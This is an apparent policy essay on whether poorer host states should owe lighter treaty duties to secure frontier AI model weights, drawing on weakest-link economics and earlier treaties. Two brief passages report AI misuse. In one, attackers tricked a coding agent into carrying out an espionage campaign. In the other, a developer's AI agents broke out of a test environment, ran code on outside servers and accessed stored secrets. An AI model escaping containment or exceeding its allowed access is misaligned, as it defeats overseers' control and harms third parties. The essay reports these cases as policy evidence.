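Sometimes a state cannot comply. A company might put model weights on rented computers without telling the government, which may have nobody who can find them. It would be fair to excuse the government and punish the company. Or a state hosting a copy of the weights might meet the standard for years and then lose control of its capital in a coup. Its remaining duty would be to warn the other states and have the copy erased, which is quick and loses little as long as the developer keeps another.

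Capacity matters more for the general duties, because a state cannot avoid those by declining to host. A ministry with three computer specialists may be unable to file reports as detailed as Germany's. Limited capacity here supports a lighter duty, such as shorter or less frequent reports, though even a small ministry can pass on an urgent warning.

### Benefit: who gains from the protection

If a poor host protects a model well, most of the people it protects live elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that full protection costs $100 million and prevents $2 billion of expected harm worldwide, 1 percent of it to the host. The host would spend $100 million to save itself $20 million. Everyone else would gain $1.98 billion, far more than the $80 million needed to cover the host's shortfall.

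This is a strong case for an assisted duty, but it compares a protected copy with an unprotected one. The rest of the world would be just as safe from theft at that site if the copy never went there. Compared with no copy, security only removes a danger that hosting creates, so the company, its local customers and the host state should pay first because they gain from hosting. Otherwise, a government could agree to host a model, leave it unsecured, and expect its neighbors to pay for protecting it.

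The benefit ground works better if the weights are already in the country when the treaty begins, or if other states want the site for their own reasons. For example, a producer state might want a backup copy far from a likely war. It also works if other states offer security funding to persuade a poor country to join. The beneficiaries would not want less protection in any of these cases, because they are paying for that protection.

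### Consent: who wrote the rules

Only 7 of the UN's 193 member states had taken part in all of seven major AI governance initiatives, and 118 had taken part in none, according to a UN count cited by the World Internet Conference's experts. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI must follow rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Schoemaker (2026) argues in *The Politics of Inevitability* that states with limited capacity are under pressure to align with a powerful bloc instead of shaping their own future.

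The complaint fits weight security well. Americans wrote RAND's five levels, and the draft SL5 standard relies on American rules for rooms where officials handle secrets. Poorer states have good reason to demand a say in which models need which level and who inspects the sites. But a fair procedure can produce a strict standard as easily as a loose one. If poorer states showed that a requirement was excessive and served only to keep them out, the right response would be to drop it for rich and poor hosts alike.

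Consent also matters in practice, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. A poor state has little bargaining power over custody, since the producer states can keep their weights away from any country that refuses the terms. It has more over the general duties, because hackers can work from almost anywhere and the other members need its police and courts even if it never hosts a model. Negotiators may have to offer it money, simpler reporting or access to AI to get its signature.

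None of the four grounds justifies a lighter custody duty. They give good reasons for others to help pay for custody, and two of them also support easier general duties.

| Ground | Lighter custody duty? | Assisted custody duty? | Lighter general duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | No; the new copy is as dangerous as the old one | Yes, paid for by producer states and their companies, unless the host insisted on having the copy | Weakly; producer states could do more of the shared work |
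| Capacity | No; a state can decline to host | Yes, if the state has good reason to host | Yes, for duties that no state can avoid |
| Benefit | No; the beneficiaries want full protection | Yes, mainly where the weights are already there or others want them there | No, but others could share the cost |
| Consent | No; an excessive standard should fall for everyone | Yes, as part of the price of joining | Possibly, as part of the price of joining |

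## Why is a duty set by the hazard hard to lighten for poor states?

Excusing a small country from guarding a dangerous AI model could do everyone great harm, because a thief needs only one copy of the model, and extra guards in other countries cannot make up for the ones missing there. A treaty can excuse the same country from cutting its emissions with almost no harm to anyone else, because emissions add up and other countries can make extra cuts instead.

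### Sums and weakest links

A public good is something that nobody can be stopped from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A stable climate is a public good, and so is a world in which no hostile group has a stolen frontier model. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and under the best-shot rule, the largest one does.

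His example of a weakest link was a low-lying island where each resident builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. If nine dikes are three meters high and the tenth is one meter high, the whole island floods once the sea rises above one meter. Raising the other nine would not help.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the same idea to relations between states in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He distinguished problems that one capable country can solve alone, problems that depend on countries' combined efforts, and problems that need every country. Climate change is of the second kind. As Anomaly explains in *Book Review* (2009), Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to have a significant effect on the climate, so the world could solve the problem without them. Polio eradication is of the third kind, because it needs every country where the virus survives.

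If the world emits 50 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year and a treaty excuses a poor country from a cut of 10 million tonnes, the exemption amounts to 0.02 percent of the total, and other countries can easily make up for it. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Decision-making* notes that countries are more tempted to leave the work to others when one country's cuts can easily replace another's. An exemption also leaves much more for others to make up if the country is large or growing fast, as China was under Kyoto.

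In eradicating smallpox, one country's efforts could not replace another's. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. If health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated the people around him, the disease would still exist. Somalia was very poor, but no amount of extra vaccination in Sweden could have made up for a lower standard in Somalia. It is doubtful that the campaign could have succeeded after Somalia's government fell in 1991, according to the same essay.

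Somalia did not choose to have smallpox, but a state can choose whether to host model weights. The world can therefore deal with a state with weak AI security by keeping the weights out of it, which health workers could not do with a virus.

### The odds of losing one copy

Suppose several host states each hold a copy of the same model. Call *p* the chance that a thief succeeds at a particular host within a year, so the chance that the host keeps its copy safe is 1 − *p*. All the copies stay safe only if every host succeeds. If the hosts' risks are independent, the chance of this is the product of their separate chances of success. Subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that a thief gets at least one copy:

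Chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the risk at the first host, p₂ is the risk at the second, and *n* is the number of hosts.

Suppose ten hosts each have a 1 percent risk of theft a year. The chance that all ten keep their copies safe is 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is 9.6 percent. If a treaty gives one poor host a lighter duty and its risk rises to 20 percent, the chance of at least one theft rises to 26.9 percent, even though the other nine hosts are as careful as before.

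That calculation assumes that thieves try every host. A thief with the time and money for only one serious attempt would choose the least protected host. The risk would then rise from 1 percent to 20 percent, and the precautions at the other nine would make no difference.

| Hosts and their yearly risk (invented figures) | Thieves try every host | A thief tries only the softest host |
|---|---|---|
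| Ten hosts at 1% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Eleven hosts at 1% | 10.5% | 1% |
| Nine hosts at 1%, one at 20% | 26.9% | 20% |
| Nine hosts at 0%, one at 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last row shows how this differs from climate policy. Even if the other nine hosts became perfectly secure, the total risk would be 20 percent, about twice what it was before the exemption. If a milder exemption raised the poor host's risk only to 5 percent, the other nine could bring the total back to 9.6 percent by reducing their own risks from 1 percent to about 0.55 percent each. But this would help only against thieves who try every host, because a thief who picked the least secure host would still have a 5 percent chance of success.

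Multiplying the chances assumes that security at one host is unrelated to security at another. But hosts may run the same software and share its flaws, which would change the totals in the table. However the risks are related, the total risk can't be lower than the risk at the weakest host. In the example, it is at least 20 percent if thieves try a host where they have a 20 percent chance of success.

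Nobody knows the real figures. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the likelihood that adversaries will steal frontier weights as an open question. The difference in theft risk between a strict site and a lax one could be much smaller than the difference between 1 percent and 20 percent, in which case a lighter duty would do less damage. The calculation shows only that other hosts cannot reliably make up for a weak one.

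Every additional copy adds some risk, even at a host that meets the standard. An eleventh host at 1 percent raises the total from 9.6 to 10.5 percent, whether the host is Switzerland or Senegal. This is a reason to keep the number of hosts small, but not to exclude poor ones in particular.

### Why a host cannot catch up later

The Kyoto Protocol let countries make up for high emissions in one year with lower emissions in another, which made sense because warming depends on emissions over many years. Some climate damage is permanent, such as the loss of a species, but later cuts can still reduce future warming.

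A host state that loses a model to theft cannot make up for it by guarding the next one better. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and the same is true of stolen weights once a thief shares them. If the thief keeps the model secret, it spreads less, but the owner still cannot get the stolen copy back or be sure there are no others.

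The risk also builds up over time. With a 20 percent chance of theft each year, the poor host in the example would have a 67 percent chance of having its copy stolen within five years. At 1 percent a year, the chance would be about 5 percent. If a treaty let the poor host keep the weights during a five-year grace period, a thief would therefore probably have the model before the full standard applied, and perfect compliance after that would not undo the theft.

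For the same reason, penalties work less well for custody than for emissions. The members of a climate treaty can require a country that misses its target to cut more in the next period. The members of a treaty on weight security could expel a careless host or make it pay compensation, but a thief would already have the model, so inspectors would need to check a site before the weights arrived.

### Who bears the harm

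Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link problems. He found that people neglect a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because no one can rely on a neighbor to do the work. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, repeats a textbook example with two players. Each player gives up 1 by contributing, and each gains 2 if both contribute but nothing if only one does. A player who expects the other to contribute does best by contributing too, because he gives up 1 and gains 2.

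This optimism depends on both players gaining more than they spend. Suppose the second player is a poor host state that would have to spend 1 but would gain only 0.5 from keeping the model safe. It would do better not to contribute, and its rich neighbor's spending would be wasted. This could easily happen with weight security, because most of the people a host protects live elsewhere.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar temptation for companies and states to spend too little on AI safety in general. Climate policy has the same problem, because most of the harm from a country's emissions also falls abroad. Security differs in how much harm one careless country can pass on to others. A small emitter causes only a small share of global warming, while a small country that hosts a complete frontier model can pass on all the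 harm that a thief could do with it.

If a thief steals an AI model from a poor state, many of the victims could be in other poor countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing most of the work of attacking about 30 organizations. According to the paper, the AI campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and unchanged passwords. Governments and hospitals with little money for IT staff are likely to have many of these weaknesses. A lighter duty for one poor state could therefore expose others that are just as poor and have less protection against the thief.

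Rich states have other ways to protect themselves. Brooks objects that a resident in the island example who wants more protection can build a dike all the way around his own land. In his version, two people each have half of a square island. Adding a dike along the inland edge makes one resident's dike 50% longer, but it protects him fully, however low his neighbor's dike is.

A rich state can do something similar by improving the security of its banks, power stations and government networks, so that a stolen model does less damage there. The comparison is imperfect, because no country can keep out a pandemic that someone starts with the help of a stolen model. But to the extent that a country's own defenses work, rich states can afford better ones.

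Brooks also points out that separate walls are wasteful. If the two islanders cooperate, they need dikes four times as long as one side of the island. If one surrounds his own land and the other then adds a dike along the rest of the coast, the total is five times that length. This saving is one reason for a rich state to help pay for a poor host's security.

### Moving copies to where the rules are easier

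The calculation so far assumes a fixed number of weakly protected copies. A lighter duty for poor states could increase that number by giving companies a reason to move there. Kyoto's exemptions let factory production move in the same way, which climate economists call carbon leakage. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, judges gave a similar reason for holding rich and poor states to the same duties.

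Building a steelworks takes years, but a company can send a copy of a model to an existing data center over a network. If three of the ten copies in the example ended up under the lighter rule, each with a 20 percent risk, the total risk would rise to about 52 percent. Negotiators who meant to make an exception for one modest national project could find they had created a cheap location for multinational companies.

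Companies may have less reason to move than this suggests. Running a frontier model for many users takes a large number of advanced chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Few poor states have much computing capacity for companies that relocate. The largest companies would also save little by moving if fixed security costs are a tiny part of a giant site's total cost.

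If poor states had a lighter rule, AI companies might move there to avoid the isolated networks and staff vetting required at the strictest sites. For large companies, this convenience may be a stronger motive than saving money. Smaller companies would also have a financial motive, because fixed costs are a larger share of their budgets.

A producer state could prevent this by controlling where its companies send weights. In August 2026, Cheung and Wang wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States had no legal tool for controlling model weights, since it had rescinded the AI Diffusion rule without replacing it. This is slightly overstated, because the June directive to Anthropic had shown that officials could restrict access to particular models. But a company planning a data center cannot tell from one emergency order which countries it will be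 allowed to use in three years.

A treaty could also limit the lighter duty to publicly owned sites or to small ones. This would discourage companies from moving, but it wouldn't make the remaining copies safer, since even a small cluster can hold the complete weights.

### Weaker models and hidden hosts

The weakest-link argument applies only when countries host the same dangerous model or models that are about equally dangerous. If nine countries host a frontier model and a tenth hosts only a small model that translates school textbooks, weak security in the tenth does not make the frontier model easier to steal, as long as its site shares no passwords or network connections with the others. The tenth country can owe much less because its model is less dangerous.

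Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. They call size an imperfect measure of risk, but argue that policymakers should not treat such different models alike. A treaty could group closed models by what they can do and set a security level for each group.

Sorting models this way would give many poor states most of what they might want from a lighter duty, because their national projects are likely to use smaller models. It would also address Blomquist and colleagues' warning that safety requirements should not unduly hold back the use of AI against poverty. But a rich country with the same small model would have the same light duty, so this would not be differentiation by wealth.

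Another assumption is that thieves can find the weakly protected host. If they could try only one of the ten hosts, chosen at random, their chance of success would be the average of the ten risks. With nine hosts at 1 percent and one at 20 percent, that average is 2.9 percent, compared with 20 percent for a thief who knew which host was weakest.

Secrecy helps protect model weights, but a treaty with lighter duties for poor states would make it hard to keep. Thieves could learn from the text which group of countries is allowed weaker protection, and companies usually advertise where their data centers are. Copying the Paris Agreement's reporting rules for custody of weights would make this worse, because they require a country to explain publicly which requirement it is relaxing. That openness is useful in a report on emissions, but a foreign intelligence service could use a similar report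 on guarding weights to find out where to break in.

The host could share these details only with inspectors. But a capable intelligence service might still learn them by bribing someone or testing the site's defenses, so relying on secrecy to justify a lower standard would be unwise.

### When anyone can download something similar

The most serious objection concerns open-weight models. If people can download a model that is just as dangerous, guarding a closed one does little for public safety, so a lighter duty to guard it would add almost no danger. The owner may still want to protect the closed model as a valuable secret.

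The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026. Cheung and Wang report that it ranked first on a leaderboard for one kind of programming, and that Moonshot published the full weights on July 27. Anyone with enough computing power can now run Kimi K3 without having to steal the weights.

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used two main tests to measure how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. One gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to turn each into a working attack. The most serious outcome was running any code the attacker chose on the target. In the other test, a model had to take over a simulated company network of about 20 computers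 in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that led to the most serious outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 for one model, 7 for another |

Kimi K3 was well ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for cyberattacks in June and reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But it was still far behind the closed models, especially on the browser flaws, so a spy who stole one of the best closed models in July 2026 would have gained abilities that no downloadable model had.

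The testers turned off the safeguards of the closed models, so the comparison does not show what ordinary customers could do with them. It is a good comparison for theft, however, because a thief would remove the safeguards too. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and used only a small set of tests, and the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found, before AISI had tested Kimi K3, that recent open-weight models performed like the leading closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By this measure, guarding a new closed model protects a lead of about half a year in cyberattack ability.

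Half a year is still valuable because, as AISI describes it, defenders can use the best closed models to prepare before anyone can have similar abilities without the safeguards. A theft on the first day would take that time away. The lead may also be longer than AISI's figure suggests, because two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match them. Its tests covered only cyberattacks, so they don't measure the gap in other areas, such as help with biological weapons.

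The Chinese government may also slow the pace at which open models catch up with closed ones. Cheung and Wang describe growing support in China for a system in which developers would publish basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. The Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The system was not yet law in August 2026. If China adopted it, stolen closed weights would stay valuable for longer, and there would be a stronger case for guarding them.

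Open-weight models are therefore a reason to let a custody duty expire. Once developers have published an open-weight model that is equally dangerous in every important respect, hosts of the older closed model could stop meeting the strict standard. A poor host would benefit most, because the standard costs it more relative to its means. But the duty would end for rich hosts on the same day, and would already apply to newer and more dangerous models.

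The objection also changes who the weakest link is. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Publishing such a model spreads it more than any badly guarded data center could. Producer states therefore have to decide what their own companies may publish before they ask poor countries to pay for guards and shielded rooms.

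### When rich hosts fall short too

Poor hosts may not be the only ones with weak security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* judged in May 2025 that AI projects fell far short of security that could stop a determined state, and it treated how to reach SL5 as an open question. Gekker and colleagues call protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

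Even a wealthy developer can lose control of its own computers, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Its AI agents broke out of a test environment and ran code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The incident was not a theft of weights by a foreign power. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human failures, including poor isolation of the test environment. They add that any organization can practice containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model.

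If rich hosts are weak, a poor state can argue that its own weakness hardly matters. Suppose each of ten hosts has a 20 percent risk of theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft that year is then 89 percent. If one poor host gets a lighter duty and its risk rises to 40 percent, the overall chance rises only to 92 percent. Its government could reasonably ask why it should spend a large part of its budget to reduce that chance by less than 3 percentage points.

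The argument is weaker against a thief who picks the least secure host, since the risk then doubles from 20 to 40 percent. It is also weaker when there are only a few copies, which is likely for the most dangerous models. If the developer keeps one copy at home with a 20 percent risk of theft, a second copy abroad with the same risk would raise the total risk to 36 percent, but one with a 40 percent risk would raise it to 52 percent.

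A treaty that demanded SL5 from Kenya while American sites were still at SL3 would be unfair and do little good, since thieves would target the American sites. Kenya could fairly refuse to secure a model more strongly than the United States secures the same model. If SL3 is too weak for that model, the treaty's members could agree to keep the model at very few sites until someone can protect it properly, and American sites would have to meet the same standard.

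## How do other treaties on dangerous activities treat poorer members?

Treaties on dangerous materials and on businesses that can easily move abroad mostly set the same standard of protection for rich and poor members, but make allowances for poorer members in money, deadlines or paperwork. The six regimes compared here also contain a few exceptions that a poor host state could cite.

### Deep-sea mining

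Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may mine the ocean floor beyond national waters only if a member state sponsors it and takes responsibility for making it follow the rules. In 2008 two small Pacific states, Nauru and Tonga, sponsored companies that wanted to explore for metals. Nauru worried about what it would owe if something went wrong. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses the mining, put the question to judges at Nauru's request.

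The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives developing states reserved mining areas, training and technology transfer. But in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found no provision that gave poorer states lighter responsibilities when they sponsor seabed mining. It held in paragraph 158 that the general duties of sponsoring states apply equally to all of them.

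The judges gave a practical reason in paragraph 159. If Nauru's duties were lighter than Germany's, a German company could set up a subsidiary in Nauru and obtain its sponsorship to escape the stricter controls. The judges feared that a spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would undermine the highest standards of protection everywhere. Under paragraph 117, sponsors also need to be more diligent about riskier activities, so they must take more care over mining a deposit than over exploring it.

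The opinion also covers precaution, the duty to act against serious damage before scientists are certain of it. The mining regulations take this duty from Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which states are to apply it "according to their capabilities". The judges concluded in paragraph 161 that precaution may therefore require more of developed sponsors. They added that the requirement depends on a state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field. On that basis, a middle-income country with strong marine science could owe more than a rich country that lacks it.

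If engineers know that a mining machine leaks oil, Nauru and Germany must both make their companies repair it. But suppose a few studies hint that mud stirred up by mining harms animals far away. Germany, which has marine research institutes, may have to investigate and act on those hints. The law may expect less of Nauru, which has about 12,000 people.

The two halves are not fully consistent. In paragraph 131, the judges also called precaution an integral part of the due diligence every sponsor owes, but they did not explain how far weak capability could reduce that duty as a whole.

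Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is a general principle of international law and supports a duty on states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. If they are right, a poor host state could claim a lighter version of that duty. It would have a good case when it comes to testing new models for dangerous abilities, which few countries can do themselves, but a weak one when it comes to guarding the weights, because bribery and stolen passwords are familiar threats.

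The judges also held that a sponsor cannot meet its duty just by signing a contract with the company. The sponsor needs laws and officials who enforce them (paragraphs 218 and 223). By the same reasoning, a host state could not leave the security of AI weights entirely to a foreign operator.

The Seabed Authority approved exploration by both companies in 2011, and both later became part of The Metals Company, a Canadian business. Foreign firms thus still work through small sponsoring states, though doing so does not loosen their general legal duties. Equal duties among treaty members also cannot stop a company from turning to a rich state outside the treaty. In April 2025 The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a mining permit from the United States, which never joined the convention.

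### Ships under any flag

The judges' phrase resembles "flags of convenience". A ship follows the laws of the state where its owner registers it, and the owner can choose almost any state. The three largest registries, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, account for more than two-fifths of the world fleet's carrying capacity. If ships registered in poor states had easier rules, much of the fleet would already qualify for them.

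Shipping treaties have a rule called "no more favourable treatment", which keeps owners from gaining an advantage by registering ships in states that have not joined. Under Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, port inspectors must hold those ships to the treaty's requirements anyway. Lawyers and diplomats also use the phrase more broadly, to mean that the same rules apply wherever a ship is registered.

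This rule clashed with CBDR when governments negotiated limits on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. In Article 2(2) of the Kyoto Protocol, the Annex I countries agreed to pursue such limits through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. China, Saudi Arabia and others concluded that any efficiency rules should bind only developed countries. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, the IMO's environment committee rejected this view in July 2011, voting 49 to 5 for a worldwide efficiency standard for new ships. China, Brazil, Chile, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia voted against. India and South Africa also objected but could not vote.

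The objectors had demanded differentiation by wealth, but they won a short delay that any state registering ships could use. According to an IMO briefing published by Cruise Industry News (2011), "the Administration", meaning the government of the state where a ship is registered, could waive the standard, and the briefing did not limit this to developing states. The waiver did not cover ships ordered four years or more after the rule took effect in 2013. MercoPress (2011) described it more narrowly, as a waiver until 2019 for new ships registered in developing countries, and pointed out that a European company could use it by registering a ship there.

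The IMO's next major plan proposed the same rules for all ships and differentiated between countries through funding. Under the draft net-zero framework, which governments approved in April 2025, any ship whose fuel was too polluting would have had to buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would have gone into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping. China and Brazil, which had voted against the 2011 standard, supported the framework along with the EU and small island states, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The main opponents were oil producers, led by the United States and Saudi Arabia.

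Governments still have not adopted the shipping emissions rules. They postponed the decision in October 2025, and the committee's latest session ended on December 4, 2026, with only an outline for a new text. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the rules would now take effect in 2029 and first apply to ships in 2030. The outline mentions a "just and equitable transition", but Carbon Brief expects weaker targets, which would mean less money for the fund. Companies might also be able to invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. One delegate warned that investors would choose profitable projects and reach small island states last, much as climate loans have tended to miss the poorest countries.

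Putting the differentiation into the fund won over two large developing countries but not the United States, which objects to any mandatory carbon price. Without a carbon price, the fund would have no money coming in.

### Nuclear material

The treaty closest to a duty to guard AI weights is the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005). The original 1979 version set levels of protection for nuclear material during international transport. In 2005 its parties agreed to extend it to material and facilities inside each country, and that amendment took effect in 2016.

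The convention sorts material into three categories by type, quantity and enrichment (the share of the uranium that is fissile uranium-235). The table shows the two materials most useful for a bomb, before any use in a reactor.

| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | Storage during international transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | More than 15 g, up to 500 g | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg | An area with controlled access |
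| II | More than 500 g, under 2 kg | More than 1 kg, under 5 kg | Constant surveillance, and a barrier with few entrances |
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | The same, plus vetted staff and guards in close contact with response forces |

These rules make no reference to the owner's wealth. Three kilograms of plutonium are Category I in both Chad and France. A state that finds the Category I requirements too demanding can make its material less dangerous. For example, diluting highly enriched uranium that contains 6 kilograms of uranium-235 to between 10 and 20 percent enrichment moves it to Category III. A host state could do much the same by replacing a frontier model with a weaker one.

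The rules for material inside a country are less exact. Under Article 2A, each state must maintain an "appropriate" system to prevent theft and must apply 12 principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". A poor state could argue that expensive guards are not practicable for it, but a rich state could use the same wording. One of the principles is a graded approach, in which protection depends on the threat, the attractiveness of the material and the consequences of losing it. It does not take a state's wealth into account.

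Under the convention, the parties owe each other very little help. Responsibility for protection rests "entirely" with each state. In Article 5, the parties promise to cooperate "to the maximum feasible extent" when someone steals or threatens to steal material, and a state may consult others about its own security at any time. No article creates a fund, but richer countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency have voluntarily paid for guards, training and equipment in poorer countries.

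More than 160 states have joined the convention, and over 130 have accepted the amendment. The convention gives inspectors no power to check the guards, and Article 6 lets states withhold information that would endanger security, so outsiders cannot tell how well most members comply. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material has fallen from more than 50 in the early 1990s to 22, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Ghana sent the last of its highly enriched uranium back to China in 2017, with American and international help, and kept its research reactor running on a safer fuel.

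Equal treatment also does not extend to powerful states' most sensitive interests. Under Article 2(5), the convention does not cover nuclear material for military purposes, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock. An AI treaty with a similar exclusion would cover a commercial data center in Kenya but not the models that the producer states' armed forces keep for themselves.

### Weapons proliferation

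The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is meant to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It binds every state, whether or not that state holds such weapons or related materials. Paragraph 2 requires all states to adopt and enforce laws against such groups making or acquiring these weapons. Paragraph 3 requires them to secure related materials, police their borders and control exports.

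Most of this corresponds to what an AI treaty would call general duties. Paragraphs 3(a) and 3(b), on accounting for materials and physically protecting them, are closer to custody duties because they matter mainly to states that have something to guard. The standard in both is "appropriate effective" measures, which leaves room for differences between a state with a large chemical industry and one with none. The resolution gives poor states no exemption or later deadline.

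Poorer states get an offer of help instead. In paragraph 7, the Council recognized that some states may lack the laws, experience or resources to comply, and invited others to assist them "as appropriate in response to specific requests". It did not specify an amount of aid or create a fund. A state has to know what it lacks before it can ask for help, and other states have no obligation to provide it.

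States were slow to report. The UN Security Council called for first reports within six months, by late October 2004. In March 2023, the chair of the monitoring committee told the Council that 185 of the 193 member states had submitted one. Only 38 states had submitted a voluntary action plan for carrying out the resolution.

These figures measure only reporting. A government can report a law that it never enforces, and a government that reports late may have no dangerous materials. Still, the figures suggest that when all governments have the same duty and no dependable help, nearly all of them can file reports without giving much evidence of what they have done. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032.

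India, Pakistan and others complained in 2004 that the UN Security Council was making laws for the whole world without negotiating them. An AI security rule imposed in the same way would have a serious consent problem, because both producer states have a veto in the Council and almost no poor states have a vote at any given time.

### Pandemics

Governments argued over common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) when they negotiated the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement. The "zero draft" of February 2023 listed CBDR among its principles. It said that states with more resources relevant to pandemics, such as vaccines and the factories to make them, should bear more responsibility. It also called for giving priority to developing countries with weak health systems.

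African governments and many other developing countries supported applying common but differentiated responsibilities to pandemics. They had waited for Covid-19 vaccines while rich countries bought more doses than they could use. The United States, EU members and other developed countries opposed it. They argued that the principle belonged to environmental law, where it rests partly on past pollution, and that no group of countries had caused pandemics in a comparable way. Some critics also feared that it would excuse governments from watching for outbreaks, even though a virus that one country misses can spread to all the others.

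The draft placed heavier duties on states with factories and money, but it set no lower standard for other states. It was still easy to suspect that the draft would excuse some states, because the label "common but differentiated responsibilities" came from treaties that had exempted China and India from emission limits.

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, without CBDR. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions. The United States had already left the talks. Article 3 makes equity a goal and a principle in place of CBDR, but other provisions keep some of its substance. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as donations. The parties also promised to help developing countries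 build their capacities.

Article 4 is the most useful part for a supporter of lighter duties. The parties agreed to strengthen prevention and surveillance progressively, taking national capacities into account. The listed measures include the safe handling of pathogens in laboratories, so the allowance for capacity covers buildings that hold something dangerous. This is an exception to the way other treaties treat concentrated hazards, since a virus that escapes from a poor country's laboratory is as contagious as one from a rich country's.

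The exception is a weak precedent so far. Governments left the details of sharing pathogens and vaccines to an annex and could not open the agreement for signature until they had adopted that annex. There is no record yet of what laboratories do under this wording. Poor countries also need laboratories to diagnose their own patients, but they can do without a copy of a frontier model.

### The ozone layer

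The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that a treaty can treat poorer members more leniently and still succeed. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam.

Article 5(1) of the Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years, but only if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person a year. Americans used more than 1 kilogram each at the time. A country of 50 million people therefore had to stay below 15,000 tonnes a year to qualify. If its use rose above that before 1999, it would lose the right to delay.

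Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to end CFC production and consumption by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries had to freeze theirs in 1999, halve them by 2005, cut them by 85 percent by 2007, and end them by 2010. The final standard was the same for both groups, unlike under the Kyoto Protocol.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added a Multilateral Fund, financed by developed countries, to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of complying. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. By the mid-2020s, the fund had approved more than $4 billion for projects in over 140 countries, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million. Donors have paid well over 90 percent of their pledges, a far better record than in climate finance. For larger projects, the fund releases money in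 installments after checks confirm that the country has made the required cuts in controlled chemicals.

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol. Nearly all developing countries met the 2010 deadline for phasing out CFCs, and worldwide use of ozone-destroying substances is about 98 percent below its peak. Some of the most serious early failures to comply came from Russia and other former Soviet states, which had no grace period. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

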